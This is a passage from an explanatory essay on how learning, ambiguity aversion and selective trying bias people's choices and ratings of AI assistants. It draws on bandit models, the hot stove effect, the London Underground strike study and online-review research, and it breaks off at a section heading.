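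### How a new AI system could lose choices

No published study seems to have tested for an ambiguity penalty in people's choices between AI systems, so what follows is inference from bets and games. Suppose a new assistant is better for the writer than her familiar one by 0.5 on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, with b fixed at 1. If she knew both well, she would pick the new one 62% of the time. If she has tried it only once and subtracts a penalty of 1 for not knowing it well, she acts as if it were worse by 0.5 and picks it 38% of the time. A model fitted to her choices would therefore give the new assistant the lower score.

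Suppose also that the penalty, like the standard error of an average, halves each time the number of trials quadruples. She would then pick the new assistant 50% of the time after four trials and 56% after sixteen. In the log, the new assistant would seem to have started worse than the familiar one and improved, although neither it nor her taste had changed. If most people in a dataset had tried the new assistant only once or twice, the ranking would stay wrong no matter how many people the dataset included.

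This avoidance can distort usage logs more than blind comparisons, because annotators in blind comparisons can read both answers before they judge. An annotator who cannot check the answers might still prefer the one in a familiar style, but none of these experiments tested that.

Novices are likely to be affected most. Like the card players who knew little about either table, someone who has barely used any assistant may stay with the one she has opened a few more times than the others. Hurried users may do the same because people under time pressure tend to repeat their earlier choices. Reading reviews may not help if they disagree. In *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (2015), Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues offered 32 people bets on cards from a mixed deck. Participants were more reluctant to bet when they had two contradictory counts of the cards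 than when they had one incomplete count.

News of an update could instead encourage people to explore, because people in the six-option game explored when they suspected that the odds had changed. They knew in advance that the odds would jump. When Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts left this out of the instructions for other participants, most never noticed the jumps. A developer who improves an assistant without announcing it may therefore win back few of the people who had stopped using it.

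A developer can't correct for unfamiliarity by adding a fixed amount to every new system's score, because the newsletter writer might also have an information bonus. Low use also doesn't show that people are avoiding ambiguity. They may have had one bad early result and never tried the system again, which is the hot stove effect.

The closest real-world evidence comes from consumer products. Trautmann and Zeckhauser describe a 2009 study by Muthukrishnan and colleagues in which consumers preferred well-established brands to cheaper, lesser-known ones, even when they considered the two equally good. The preference was strongest among people who also avoided betting on an urn with unknown contents. This suggests that ambiguity aversion plays a part in real purchases, but brands also differ in reputation and in how much buyers trust them, as AI companies would.

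## Do people stop trying alternatives too soon?

Consumers who pass over an unfamiliar brand may be making a mistake, or they may have correctly judged that it isn't worth trying. Premature exploitation means settling on one option while trying others would still be worthwhile. Researchers identify it by comparing people's choices with the best plan available to someone with the same information. Someone who settles on the second-best option has not necessarily made a mistake, because even the best plan sometimes stops before reaching the best option.

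### When another trial is worth its cost

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the standard rule for costly search in 1979. In its simplest form, a person should try a new option if

c < E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here c is the one-off cost of the trial, z is the value of staying with her present option for as long as she expects to need one, and x is the unknown value of the new option over the same time. E is the average over the possible values of x. Outcomes worse than her present option count as zero because she can go back to it.

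In the earlier example, the newsletter writer's familiar assistant succeeds 60% of the time, and the third assistant is equally likely to have a success rate of 40% or 80%. Suppose she has 50 issues left to write, and ten are enough to tell which rate is correct. On average, she loses nothing during those ten. If the rate is 80%, switching gives her eight extra usable drafts over the other 40 issues. The chance of that is one in two, so the trial is worth four drafts on average. If a usable draft saves her two hours, she should try the third assistant unless setting it up would take more than eight hours. With only 15 issues left, the trial would be worth one hour.

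Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019), in *Sources of suboptimality in a minimalistic explore–exploit task*, tested people in a game simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best plan exactly. Participants imagine spending a known number of days in a city. Each day they either try a new restaurant or return to the best one so far, whose quality never changes. They know how the quality of new restaurants varies, and they want the highest total rating over the trip.

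The best plan is to explore first and then switch, once, to the best restaurant found. Returning to a favourite and exploring later makes no sense, because a discovery is worth more when more days remain to enjoy it. The right moment to switch depends only on the best rating so far and the number of days left. As an illustration, suppose that new ratings are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. With T days left, including today, and a best rating of m, she should explore today if

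50 + (T − 1) × E[max(m, x)] > T × m

The left side is the average rating of a new restaurant today plus the rating of the better of the old and new restaurants on every later day. The right side is her total from returning to her favourite every day. The two are equal when m = 100 × √T/(1 + √T). She should therefore stop exploring once she has found a restaurant rated 67 with four days left, 75 with nine, or 80 with sixteen. The formula doesn't include the length of the whole trip.

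The 49 laboratory participants and 143 online participants stopped exploring when their best restaurant rating passed a threshold that depended on the proportion of the trip left. Someone with five days left of a ten-day trip faces the same choice as someone starting a five-day trip, yet people explored less in the first case. They also switched back and forth between new restaurants and old favourites too often. Song and colleagues found that adding bias and noise to the best plan did not explain this behaviour.

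A rule based on proportions could make people stop too early on long trips and too late on short ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people time the switch badly than that they always switch too soon. No one appears to have tested whether people judge AI tools in the same way. If they do, someone who has used assistants for years might settle for a worse one than a newcomer with just as many tasks ahead.

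### Learning traps

The restaurant participants knew how good an untried restaurant was likely to be. People often have to work this out from experience, and they can stop exploring because they drew the wrong conclusion. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In their experiments, people decided whether to approach or avoid bees that differed in several visible features, two of which were needed to tell good bees from bad ones. Most people learned the two-feature rule when they saw the outcome whether or not they approached. When they saw it only if they approached, fewer than 25% learned the rule, and most relied on a single feature and avoided some good bees.

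*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) used a simpler version with a machine and wooden blocks, which were black or white and spotted or striped. Under one rule, white striped blocks brought a loss and the other three kinds brought a reward. A person who tries a white striped block and loses may decide that all striped blocks are bad. If she then tries only spotted blocks, she gets a reward every time, so her results keep fitting her rule and she never learns that black striped blocks bring a reward too.

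The 42 adults in Liquin and Gopnik's first study explored too little to learn the true rule. Children aged four to seven explored more and learned the rule better, even though they, like the adults, expected unfamiliar blocks that resembled a bad one to be bad too. When the last study gave each group the kind of evidence the other had gathered, adults learned like children and children learned like adults. Adults could therefore understand the rule but had not collected the evidence for it. However, the children collected rewards less efficiently than the adults.

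Learning traps are difficult to escape. Rich and Gureckis tried several interventions they expected to weaken the trap, but people kept falling into it. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* tracked eye movements in two experiments with 324 people, and many of them also fell into a trap. In two further experiments with 316 people, those caught in a trap rarely noticed when the rule changed, even after the experimenters had prompted them to expect a change. Seeing what someone else chose, without seeing the outcome, helped people escape in two of three other experiments.

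Something similar could happen with AI systems, though this is an inference from studies involving bees and blocks. Suppose an assistant invents a quotation when the newsletter writer asks it to search the web and summarise a long report. The fault occurs only when it does both at once, but she concludes that it can't handle long documents and gives it only short ones from then on. Her later ratings are all high, but they cover only short documents. If the developer fixes the fault, she is unlikely to notice.

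### The London Underground strike

Commuters have years to improve their routes, far longer than the minutes laboratory participants get to learn a game. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of that time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to check whether these commuters returned to their old routes afterwards.

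The researchers studied 18,113 people who travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day between 19 January and 15 February and on at least one strike day. They defined each person's usual journey as the pair of entry and exit stations that person used most often before the strike. They compared people who departed from their usual journey during the strike with people who kept to it. The comparison group is necessary because some people with a regular routine will break it in any given week, even without a strike.

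Before the strike, commuters made their usual journey about 84% of the time. Afterwards, the rate fell by about one percentage point among those who had kept to that journey during the strike, and by 5.7 points more among those who had not. Among 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every day before the strike, the share travelling by a different route on 14 February was 5.4 points (about one in 20) higher for those the strike had diverted than for those it had not.

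That figure depends on how the researchers decided who had been diverted. People who left their usual route during the strike may have been more flexible to begin with, or may have had better alternatives nearby. Larcom and colleagues also compared people by whether the strike had closed their usual entry or exit station, which commuters could not control, and found a difference of 2.6 points. This figure is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group also had to change route when a station along the way closed. The records end little more than a week after the strike, so they can't show how many people changed for good. One commuter alternated between her old and new routes for a few days before settling on the new one, so she seems to have been comparing them rather than forming a new habit.

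Diverted commuters cut their travel time by about 1% more than the others, or 20 seconds on a typical 32-minute journey. This average includes everyone who went back to their old route, so those who switched probably gained much more. Commuters generally changed routes more where the Underground map distorted distances more, which suggests that they had been missing better routes because they were misinformed.

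Larcom and colleagues used Weitzman's rule to test whether commuters had judged that looking for a better route was too much trouble. They valued a saving of 40 seconds a day over four years at about £380. If commuters had been searching optimally, trying their most promising untried route for one day would have had to cost them more than that, which the researchers found implausible.

The £380 figure looks high. Saving forty seconds on each of about 1,000 working days comes to 11 hours, so the calculation values commuting time at about £34 an hour. At £10 an hour, the saving would be worth about £110. That still seems a high cost for trying one unfamiliar journey, and the strike had produced the saving after only two days of disruption. But a commuter choosing for herself might test several routes before finding a better one, and would also have to decide which to test. In the final version,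 Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) wrote that search costs "alone" were unlikely to explain the behaviour, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better. About 95% of diverted commuters apparently found nothing better, so most of them may have been right to stay with their usual route.

### Paying people to try another search engine

Search engines are closer to AI assistants, because anyone can try a different one in seconds. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a browser extension tracked people's search engine use for more than two months. At the start, 96% of the 1,461 people in the final US sample used Google for most of their searches.

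The researchers asked some Google users, chosen at random, which search engine they wanted and then helped them set it up. Only 1.2% chose Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. After the two weeks, with no further payment, those who had switched also had to choose a search engine, and 33% kept Bing.

People who accept $10 to switch may care less about search engines than those who refuse. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, we can account for this by counting everyone who was offered a payment, including those who refused. In the last week of the experiment, this group made 22% of its searches on Bing, compared with 2.5% in the group that had only made a choice. Using Bing therefore changed what a substantial minority wanted, at least for the six weeks after payments ended.

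After two weeks, those who accepted the $10 offer rated Bing's overall quality higher on average, by about a third of the gap they had originally seen between it and Google. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, yet they ended up rating its links only slightly less relevant than they had at the start. Google users had apparently expected Bing's results to be nearly as bad as results in reverse order.

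In the exit survey, 66% of the people who kept Bing after the two-week trial said it was better than they had expected, which suggests that they had stopped exploring too soon. But 57% said they had got used to it, which suggests that using Bing changed their preferences. If so, their earlier choice of Google may have been right at the time. Bing also gives its users reward points, which may matter more to people who answer surveys for money, as these participants did.

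People can also stay with a new option without preferring it. Allcott and colleagues paid a third group $10 to use Bing for only two days and did not ask them to choose again. After two months, those who accepted the offer still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Of those who had kept it and answered the exit survey, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it. Their search histories alone would not have distinguished those who preferred Bing from those who had not got around to switching back.

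Even so, most people were not losing much by staying with Google. The researchers estimate that removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24% of the market they studied, but would benefit the average person by only $6 a year. They also estimate that a typical user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. On these figures, the average person would take about six months to recoup the cost of a two-week trial. Many people could reasonably decide not to bother, although a shorter trial would cost less.

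### When people explore too much

Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, found that the same people explored too little in one game and too much in another. Twenty students, who had to learn the payoffs by playing, played two games of 100 turns, each with 144 unmarked keys on a screen. A key won or lost money the first time a student pressed it and always paid zero after that. In the "rare treasures" game, a new key lost 1 shekel 90% of the time and won 10 shekels otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1 shekels. In the "rare disasters" game, the gains and losses were reversed, so a new key lost 0.1 shekels on average.

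In the treasures game, students should have chosen a new key every time, but in the last 20 turns they did so only 31% of the time. In the disasters game, they should have stopped trying new keys by then, but still chose them 69% of the time. In both games they gave too little weight to rare outcomes. Teodorescu and Erev suggest this happens because people rely on a few past experiences. A person who recalls five random results from the treasures game has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of recalling no treasure.

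Some of the exploration had nothing to do with payoffs. In a second study, 20 other students still chose new keys in about 13% of the last turns when every new key lost 1 shekel, and in only about 75% when every new key won 1 shekel. Exploring is more valuable with assistants than with these keys, because someone who finds a better assistant can keep using it, whereas a student who found a treasure could not use that key again to win more.

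People also don't always adjust how much they explore to what it costs. Teodorescu and Erev describe a 2003 study by Zwick and colleagues in which people looked for an apartment in a simulated market. They searched too little when searching was free and too much when it was costly, even though the researchers had told them how the payoffs worked.

People may therefore try a new AI system too little or too much, depending on whether its rare outcomes are good or bad. If the system is usually slightly worse than the familiar one but occasionally saves a whole day, people may give up on it too early. If it usually gives pleasing answers but occasionally makes a serious mistake, they may keep trying it for longer than they should. Both predictions are extrapolated from a game with small stakes.

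### When settling early is a mistake

Settling early is most likely to be a mistake when trying an alternative takes little time or effort, going back is easy, and the person will make the same choice many more times. London commuters met all these conditions, and a minority of them did better after the strike forced them to experiment. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* also found that people tend to collect too little information, even after allowing for their limited time and mental resources. When only a few uses are left, or the options are nearly equally good, settling early loses little and may be the best plan. Failing to find the best option is weak evidence of a mistake unless researchers also know how much time and effort the search would have taken.

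Choices between AI assistants vary in these respects. A person can put the same question to two chatbots in a minute, but a company that has built its software around one model might need weeks to test another. None of the experiments described here measured how much people would gain by trying other AI systems for longer, so we don't know how common it is for AI users to stop trying alternatives too soon. Usage logs can help to answer a separate question, whether people narrow their use over time.

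For preference data, it often doesn't matter whether a person was right to stop. A writer who sensibly rejects the third assistant because setup would take too long leaves the same record as one who never considered it, and neither record shows how much the writer would have liked it. A developer who treats their choices as informed preferences will make the same error in both cases. The difference matters when the developer tries to get better data. Quicker setup may persuade the first writer to try the assistant, but the second may need a reason to think that exploring is worthwhile. Requiring everyone to explore would produce more data but take time from people who already had the right option. The strike lengthened diverted commuters' journeys by 4.5 minutes on average while it lasted, and most of them didn't find a better route.

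## Which way does selective trying bias average ratings?

When people stop trying an assistant because of bad luck, they produce no later ratings to correct the early ones, so their average ratings tend to be too low. But people also stop testing once they are satisfied, and companies often hear only from the users who stayed, both of which push averages up.

### The hot stove effect

Suppose the newsletter writer's second assistant is exactly as good as her first, but its first two drafts happen to be poor. She goes back to the first assistant, and her low opinion of the second never changes. If those two drafts had been excellent, she would have kept using the second assistant, and more typical drafts would soon have lowered her opinion to the right level. Further use corrects her overestimates but not her underestimates, because she stops using an assistant she underrates.

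Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They showed that anyone who repeats what has worked will become biased against risky and novel options, so a person can look averse to uncertainty without disliking it.

People who adapt slowly or imprecisely are less prone to the effect because they give a disappointing option more chances, which also means they stay longer with options that really are bad. Random exploration, which people show in the Horizon Task, should also reduce the effect somewhat, since it occasionally brings them back to an option they had dropped.

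A review chapter, *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), describes studies in which the effect can explain risk aversion and mistrust. For example, someone who refuses to trust strangers never finds out how many would have been honest.

### Denrell's two-period model

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias appears even if people only try an option less often after a bad start, without avoiding it completely. In his main example, an option's results follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice. If the average of those two results is positive, she tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. She then averages all her results with equal weight.

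Her expected final average is −0.141, although the true mean is 0. The average of her first two results is equally likely to be positive or negative, and in either case it lies 0.564 from zero on average. After a good start, she collects ten more results, which average zero in expectation, so her expected final average is 0.564 × 2/12, or 0.094. After a bad start, she collects only one more, so it is −0.564 × 2/3, or −0.376. Both starts are equally likely, so her overall expected average is the midpoint of 0.094 and −0.376, which is −0.141.

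Denrell's general formula covers k first trials, followed by h more if their average exceeds a cut-off c and l more if it does not:

expected final average = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results, and the true mean is still 0. With the numbers above, the last factor is 1 and the rest is −12.73/90.24, or −0.141 again. The last factor shrinks as the cut-off moves away from the true mean, because luck in the first trials then rarely changes what the learner does next.

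When the cut-off is 0, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation σ, and is −0.705 when σ is 5. If two assistants are equally good on average, the more erratic one will therefore tend to get lower ratings. The bias becomes positive if h is smaller than l, so a tester who investigates every failure at length but accepts early successes will overrate what she tests.

Denrell also reports that 58.7% of final averages are negative when the standard deviation is 1, and 58.3% when it is 5. An exact calculation gives 58.5% in both cases, so the small difference is probably simulation error. About 37% of runs that start well end with a negative average, but only 20% of those that start badly end with a positive one.

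The bias arises because the weight of the learner's first average depends on its value. More careful averaging would not help, because she has already remembered every result accurately and weighted them all equally. If the first average covers k trials and n more follow, it keeps a weight of k/(k + n) in the final average, and the bias is the covariance between the first average and this weight. The covariance is negative whenever a better start leads to more trials, because a better start then gets less weight.

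Denrell proved that the expected average is too low for any distribution with a finite mean, not just a normal one, provided that the learner always makes at least one more trial and makes more of them the better her start was. If the distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, most learners end up with an average below the true mean. Giving more weight to recent results does not remove the bias.

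### Learners who allow for small samples

A more sophisticated learner would trust three results less than twelve. A Bayesian learner does this by starting from a prior belief about how good such options usually are and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Denrell showed that these learners' estimates are right on average across many learners and options, provided the prior matches how the options actually vary.

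Even so, most of these learners end up with a belief below the prior mean. Denrell simulated Bayesian learners who made two trials and then ten more or one more, as before, with true means distributed around 0 with a variance of 1. When individual results also had a variance of 1, 53.4% of the learners ended up believing their option was below average. When results had a variance of 5, 57.7% did. The learners' beliefs still average out to the prior mean because the pessimists, who have seen few results, hold milder beliefs than the smaller group of optimists.

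This could matter for preference data, which often record only which option a person favours. If each of these learners had voted on whether her option was better or worse than a typical one, 57.7% would have voted "worse", although half of the options were better. The average of their numerical estimates would have been correct.

Ratings that are right on average across assistants can still be wrong for individual ones. After a few trials, a Bayesian learner's belief is still close to her prior, so she will tend to underrate an exceptionally good assistant even if she tries every assistant equally often.

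### Data gathered by algorithms

Companies often let an algorithm choose which version of a product to test next, and these algorithms also favour versions that have done well so far. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved that, under two conditions, the average recorded for each option at any time fixed in advance is, in expectation, either correct or too low. The first condition is that a better record must never make the algorithm less likely to pick an option. The second is that when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks.

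Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions, including some that add a bonus for options they have rarely tried. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, an algorithm with such a bonus produced a smaller bias than one that always picked the option with the best average. This suggests that the information bonus people show in the Horizon Task would reduce the hot stove effect but not remove it.

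Nie and colleagues worked out the bias exactly for a test with three trials. The algorithm tries each of two options once and gives the third trial to whichever did better, or to the first option if they tie. If the options succeed with probabilities p and q, the biases are

first option: −½ p(1 − p)q
second option: −½ q(1 − q)(1 − p)

The writer's first two assistants have true success rates of 60% and 70%, but their expected averages are 51.6% and 65.8%. Both averages are too low relative to the assistants' own true rates, and the gap between them is about 14 points instead of 10.

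### When averages come out too high

The result holds only for an option and a time the analyst fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, warned that practitioners could wrongly conclude from it that their averages were always underestimates. They proved that trying more of what looks good lowers averages, but that stopping when ratings look good or reporting only the option that came out best raises them.

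The writer might test an assistant with a true success rate of 60% until it produces a usable draft, then record the share of drafts that were usable. In 60% of cases she stops after one draft and records 100%. Otherwise she records a half, a third or less. For a true rate of p, the recorded share averages p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is 77% here. The average is too high because she stops when a draft succeeds, so a test that starts with a success has no later drafts that could lower its score.

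Reporting only the winner has a similar effect. If a user tries three equally good assistants once each and reports the best result, that result will average 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean. Each result is unbiased before the user picks one, but the user is likely to pick one that was lucky.

For an option chosen in advance, Shin and colleagues give a formula that covers both sampling and stopping:

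bias = −Cov(average, number of trials) / expected number of trials

Selective trying biases average ratings downward when high averages tend to come with many trials, as happens when people return to what they like. The bias is upward when people stop at the first success, because high averages then tend to come with few trials.

When someone uses the results to decide what to sample, when to stop and which option to choose, the biases work in opposite directions, and no general rule tells us which is larger. Shin and colleagues proved the direction for one algorithm, lil'UCB, which looks for the best option, stops when it has tried one option much more than all the others combined, and reports that option. The reported option's average is always too high in expectation. The same kind of algorithm can thus underrate every option at a fixed time and still overrate the one it reports.

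### Three ways to average ratings of an assistant

Applying these results to AI ratings is an inference, and the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose many people rate an assistant after every use and behave like the learner in Denrell's main example. They all have the same taste, and the assistant's true mean rating is 0. For the last row of the table, suppose instead that each person tries each of three equally good assistants twice.

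| Ratings in the average | Expected result (truth: 0) |
|---|---|
| Each person's own average, then averaged over people | −0.14 |
| All ratings pooled, with equal weight for each rating | 0 |
| Own averages of people who stayed after a good start | +0.09 |
| Own averages of people who cut back after a bad start | −0.38 |
| Each person's average for the assistant that did best | +0.60 |

The first two rows use the same ratings but give different results. Pooling recovers the true mean because, as Shin and colleagues proved, the expected total of the ratings equals the true mean times the expected number of ratings. People who start well supply twelve ratings each and people who start badly supply three, so the heavy users' ordinary later ratings dilute the early luck of both groups.

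However, pooling fails if people's tastes differ. Suppose half of the users would rate the assistant 4 out of 5 in the long run and the other half 2, so the true average across users is 3. If each user in the first group leaves twelve ratings and each user in the second leaves three, the pooled average is 3.6. Averaging each person's ratings first would fix this problem but bring back the hot stove effect. An analyst who knows only that happy users rate more often can't tell which method is closer to the truth, so they need one of the statistical corrections discussed later.

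A company that surveys only the people who stayed faces both problems. Those people's early ratings were partly luck, which explains the +0.09. The company could remove that bias by counting only ratings made after the decision to stay, because those ratings didn't affect the decision. It still wouldn't learn anything about people with other tastes who left. As the people who would rate the assistant 2 leave, the average among current users rises from 3 to 4, even though neither the assistant nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

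The bias is largest in the last row, where a company asks people to rate only their favourite. It should shrink as people keep using that favourite, since further use corrects overestimates. New subscribers would therefore overrate their chosen assistants more than long-standing subscribers would, if the two groups' tastes were otherwise alike.

### Evidence from online reviews

The hot stove effect can spread between shoppers, because one person's bad rating discourages others from trying a product, so fewer people can correct it. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2018) found that, in more than 80 million online ratings, items with high averages attracted more new ratings than items with low ones. Better products deserve more customers, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the averages are wrong. But computer simulations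 showed that it would make averages too low, especially for items with few ratings, and the researchers found the predicted biases in an experiment and in large sets of real ratings. The bias also led to mistakes in ranking items with few ratings. A newly released AI system with a handful of public reviews would be exposed to the same bias.

*The fateful first consumer review* (2021) compared vacuum cleaner models sold by both Amazon and Best Buy. More than 30% of them got a positive first review in one shop and a negative one in the other. In the shop where the first review was negative, the model had fewer and worse reviews even after 36 months. Quality can't explain the difference, since the models were the same, but some of it might come from lasting differences between the shops, such as their delivery or their customers.

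Other evidence suggests that ratings are too high. Sterner (2026) notes in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of empirical research, that only buyers write reviews, and that buyers may have expected to like the product more than other people did. Buyers with extreme experiences are also more likely to write a review. Sterner describes an experiment by Fradkin and Holtz in which some Airbnb guests received coupons for reviewing properties that had no reviews yet. These reviews were more negative than the ones guests wrote unprompted, which suggests that people who normally stay silent are less satisfied. But the direction varies. A study of hotels found that very dissatisfied guests posted reviews more often than very satisfied ones.

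The closest parallel to ratings by people who stayed comes from Steam, an online shop for computer games. In October 2019, Steam began asking players for a review after what appears to be about three hours of play, by which time many who disliked a game would have given up. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare reviews written just above and just below three hours of play, before and after the change. The number of reviews just above the threshold rose to 4.25 times the number just below it, and the positive share just above rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the share just below.

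The 6.6 points measure the effect of asking for a review, not of playing longer, because players just below the threshold had played almost as long. But the prompt greatly increased the number of reviews from people who had kept playing, which gave them more weight in a game's overall score.

The prompt also made the reviews less responsive to change. Chen and colleagues used reviews from the first two hours of play to track how each game was being received from month to month. Before the prompt, 73% of a month's movement in these early reviews also showed up in reviews just above the threshold, compared with only 18% afterwards. Just below the threshold, the figure fell from 81% to 64%. Part of the drop above the threshold occurred because scores close to 100% have little room to move, so less movement doesn't necessarily mean the reviews hold less information. Still, a developer who asks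 for feedback only after a certain amount of use could easily miss a problem that is driving newcomers away.

### When more data help

Denrell notes that the bias disappears as the number of trials grows. This is true only if people keep trying the option that disappointed them. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, proved that an option's average approaches its true mean if the number of trials of that option grows without limit. Growth in the expected number of trials is not enough. In one of their examples, a learner drops an option for good if the first result is extreme and otherwise keeps trying it forever. If extreme results occur 5% of the time, the expected number of trials rises indefinitely, but in 5% of cases the average stays at that first result.

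In Denrell's model, adding a million people who behave the same way makes the estimate of −0.141 more precise but no less biased. If satisfied users supply unlimited ratings while disappointed ones still stop after three, the average over people falls further, to −0.188. If everyone makes 20 trials before deciding whether to make one more or ten, the bias shrinks to −0.025. If disappointed users make as many further trials as satisfied ones, the bias disappears.

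More reviews can dilute the effect of an unlucky start on a product's overall score, as long as people keep buying, but the problem may never go away for individual readers. Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2024), in *Social Learning with Limited Attention*, modelled shoppers who read only the first few reviews on a page that shows the newest first. A bad review at the top puts buyers off, so it stays there longer. In the simplest case, each shopper reads one review, and 60% buy after a good review and 20% after a bad one. A good review then stays at the top for an average of 1.7 shoppers and a bad one for five. Even if half of all reviews are good, 75% of shoppers will see a bad one.

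In this example, the average of all reviews is unbiased, and only the selection people read is distorted. Baek and colleagues found that the effect persists however long the process runs. It also remained in simulations where buyers already liked the product, and it could outweigh the upward bias this caused. Their evidence is theoretical, but the same mechanism would apply to people who judge an AI system by the latest few posts about it.

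More reviews don't correct for who chooses to write them either, Sterner concludes, because every new batch comes from the same self-selected group. An assistant with ten million ratings from contented subscribers may have a very precise average, but that average excludes the newsletter writer, who left after two poor drafts.

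## What goes wrong when a system assumes people already know what they like?

When the newsletter writer leaves an assistant, she stops rating it, but her choices are still recorded. Every issue she writes with another assistant looks like new evidence against the one she left.

Suppose she starts with two assistants, A and B, which each produce a usable draft 60% of the time. She tries both once, tries both again if the results tie, and from then on uses whichever has the better average. A's first draft is usable and B's is not. B's average is now zero and A's will always be higher, so she never uses B again. After twenty issues, the log shows 19 uses of A and one of B.

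An analyst who applies the standard choice formula, with b fixed at 1, concludes that A is worth about 2.9 points (ln 19) more to her than B. He has good reason to feel confident, because if she had known the two were equally good and picked between them at random, only one log in 52,000 would show exactly 19 uses of A. But her actual way of choosing produces this log whenever A's first draft succeeds and B's fails, which happens 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4).

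An analyst who knew her rule could infer how the first two drafts turned out. He would learn nothing from the other 18 choices, because they follow from those two results. If he started by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, he would now give B a one in six chance of being the better assistant. After 200 issues, his estimate would still be one in six, but the standard estimate of A's lead would have risen to ln 199, or about 5.3.

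These errors can cancel out across many people, since as many will have had bad luck with A as with B, but not if everyone already knows A well and B is new. Suppose both succeed 60% of the time, but people know this only about A, and they drop B for good once its average falls below 60%. Sooner or later, each person will see a run of failures that takes B's average below that. They all end up with A, and their combined choices make it look as if everyone prefers it.

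### Inferring values from a learner's choices

Chan and colleagues call the analyst's task the inverse bandit. An observer sees which options a player picks in a bandit task, but not the payoffs, and tries to work out how good each option is. This is part of inverse reinforcement learning, a field in which researchers infer people's goals from their behaviour and usually treat those people as experts who make occasional mistakes.

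Chan and colleagues simulated players who chose among four options using five different learning strategies. One observer knew the player's strategy, and another assumed that the player was a noisy expert. After five choices, the first observer always had the better estimate of the options' true success rates. For three of the five strategies, the second observer's estimate was worse than one made without seeing any choices.

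### When the system acts on what it infers

An AI system may also use its inferences to decide what a person gets next. Chan and colleagues call this the assistive multi-armed bandit. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the system either grants the request or picks another option. The person then sees the result, but the system observes only her requests.

The simplest way to help a writer choose between two assistants is to give her the one she has asked for most often. This works well if she is a noisy expert, meaning that she knows which is better but sometimes asks for the other by mistake. If she asks for the better one 80% of the time, and her slips are independent, the worse one will lead after eleven requests only about 1% of the time, and the risk shrinks quickly with more requests. Chan and colleagues proved that, on average, such a system makes only a finite number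 of mistakes, however long it runs.

The same method can fail with a greedy learner, who always asks for the option with the best average so far. Suppose the writer knows that her familiar assistant succeeds 60% of the time, and she first tries a new one whose true rate is 70%. There is a 30% chance that its first draft fails. If it does, she asks for the familiar assistant next, so each has one request. Even if the system breaks the tie by opening the new assistant again, and the draft is good, its average is only 50%. She asks for the familiar one again, which makes it the most requested, and the system opens it every time from then on. She gets no more results from the better assistant, so she never changes her mind.

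Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of lock-in can happen when one option's value is known and the other's is not. More data will average out a noisy expert's mistakes because they are independent of one another, but it may not correct a greedy learner's early mistake, which causes the later choices that seem to confirm it. A system could escape this lock-in by occasionally opening the other assistant.

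Some people who choose badly on their own are easy to help. A "win-stay, lose-shift" user keeps an option after a success and switches after a failure. With two assistants that succeed 60% and 70% of the time, she would use the better one in only 57% of weeks, no matter how long she continued. But her next request always shows whether the last draft was usable, so a system given her rule can work out every result and follow the best possible strategy for her. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, she had 3.5 fewer successes with this help than if she had always had the best option. The best unassisted player did only slightly better, with a loss of 3.2.

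The table shows how many successes users gained or lost over 50 rounds with the system's help, compared with choosing alone.

| How the simulated user chooses | System knows how she learns | System treats her as a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
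| Adds a bonus for uncertainty, with some noise | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.7 | −1.5 |

In four of the five cases, users did worse with a system that assumed they already knew what they liked than with no system. The small loss in the last row of the middle column occurred because the training method found only approximately optimal ways to help. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. For example, a system trained to help win-stay, lose-shift users reduced successes by 0.6 for users in the first row.

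Across a dozen strategies, the system helped more when a user's first five requests carried more information about which option was best. If real people resemble these simulated users, a developer can learn more from a switch right after a bad answer than from a long run of use without switching. But people don't follow these strategies strictly. In the time-pressure experiment described earlier, people often repeated a choice that had just given a poor reward, and a system that treated every repeat as a success would have misread them.

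### When a learner reveals more than an expert

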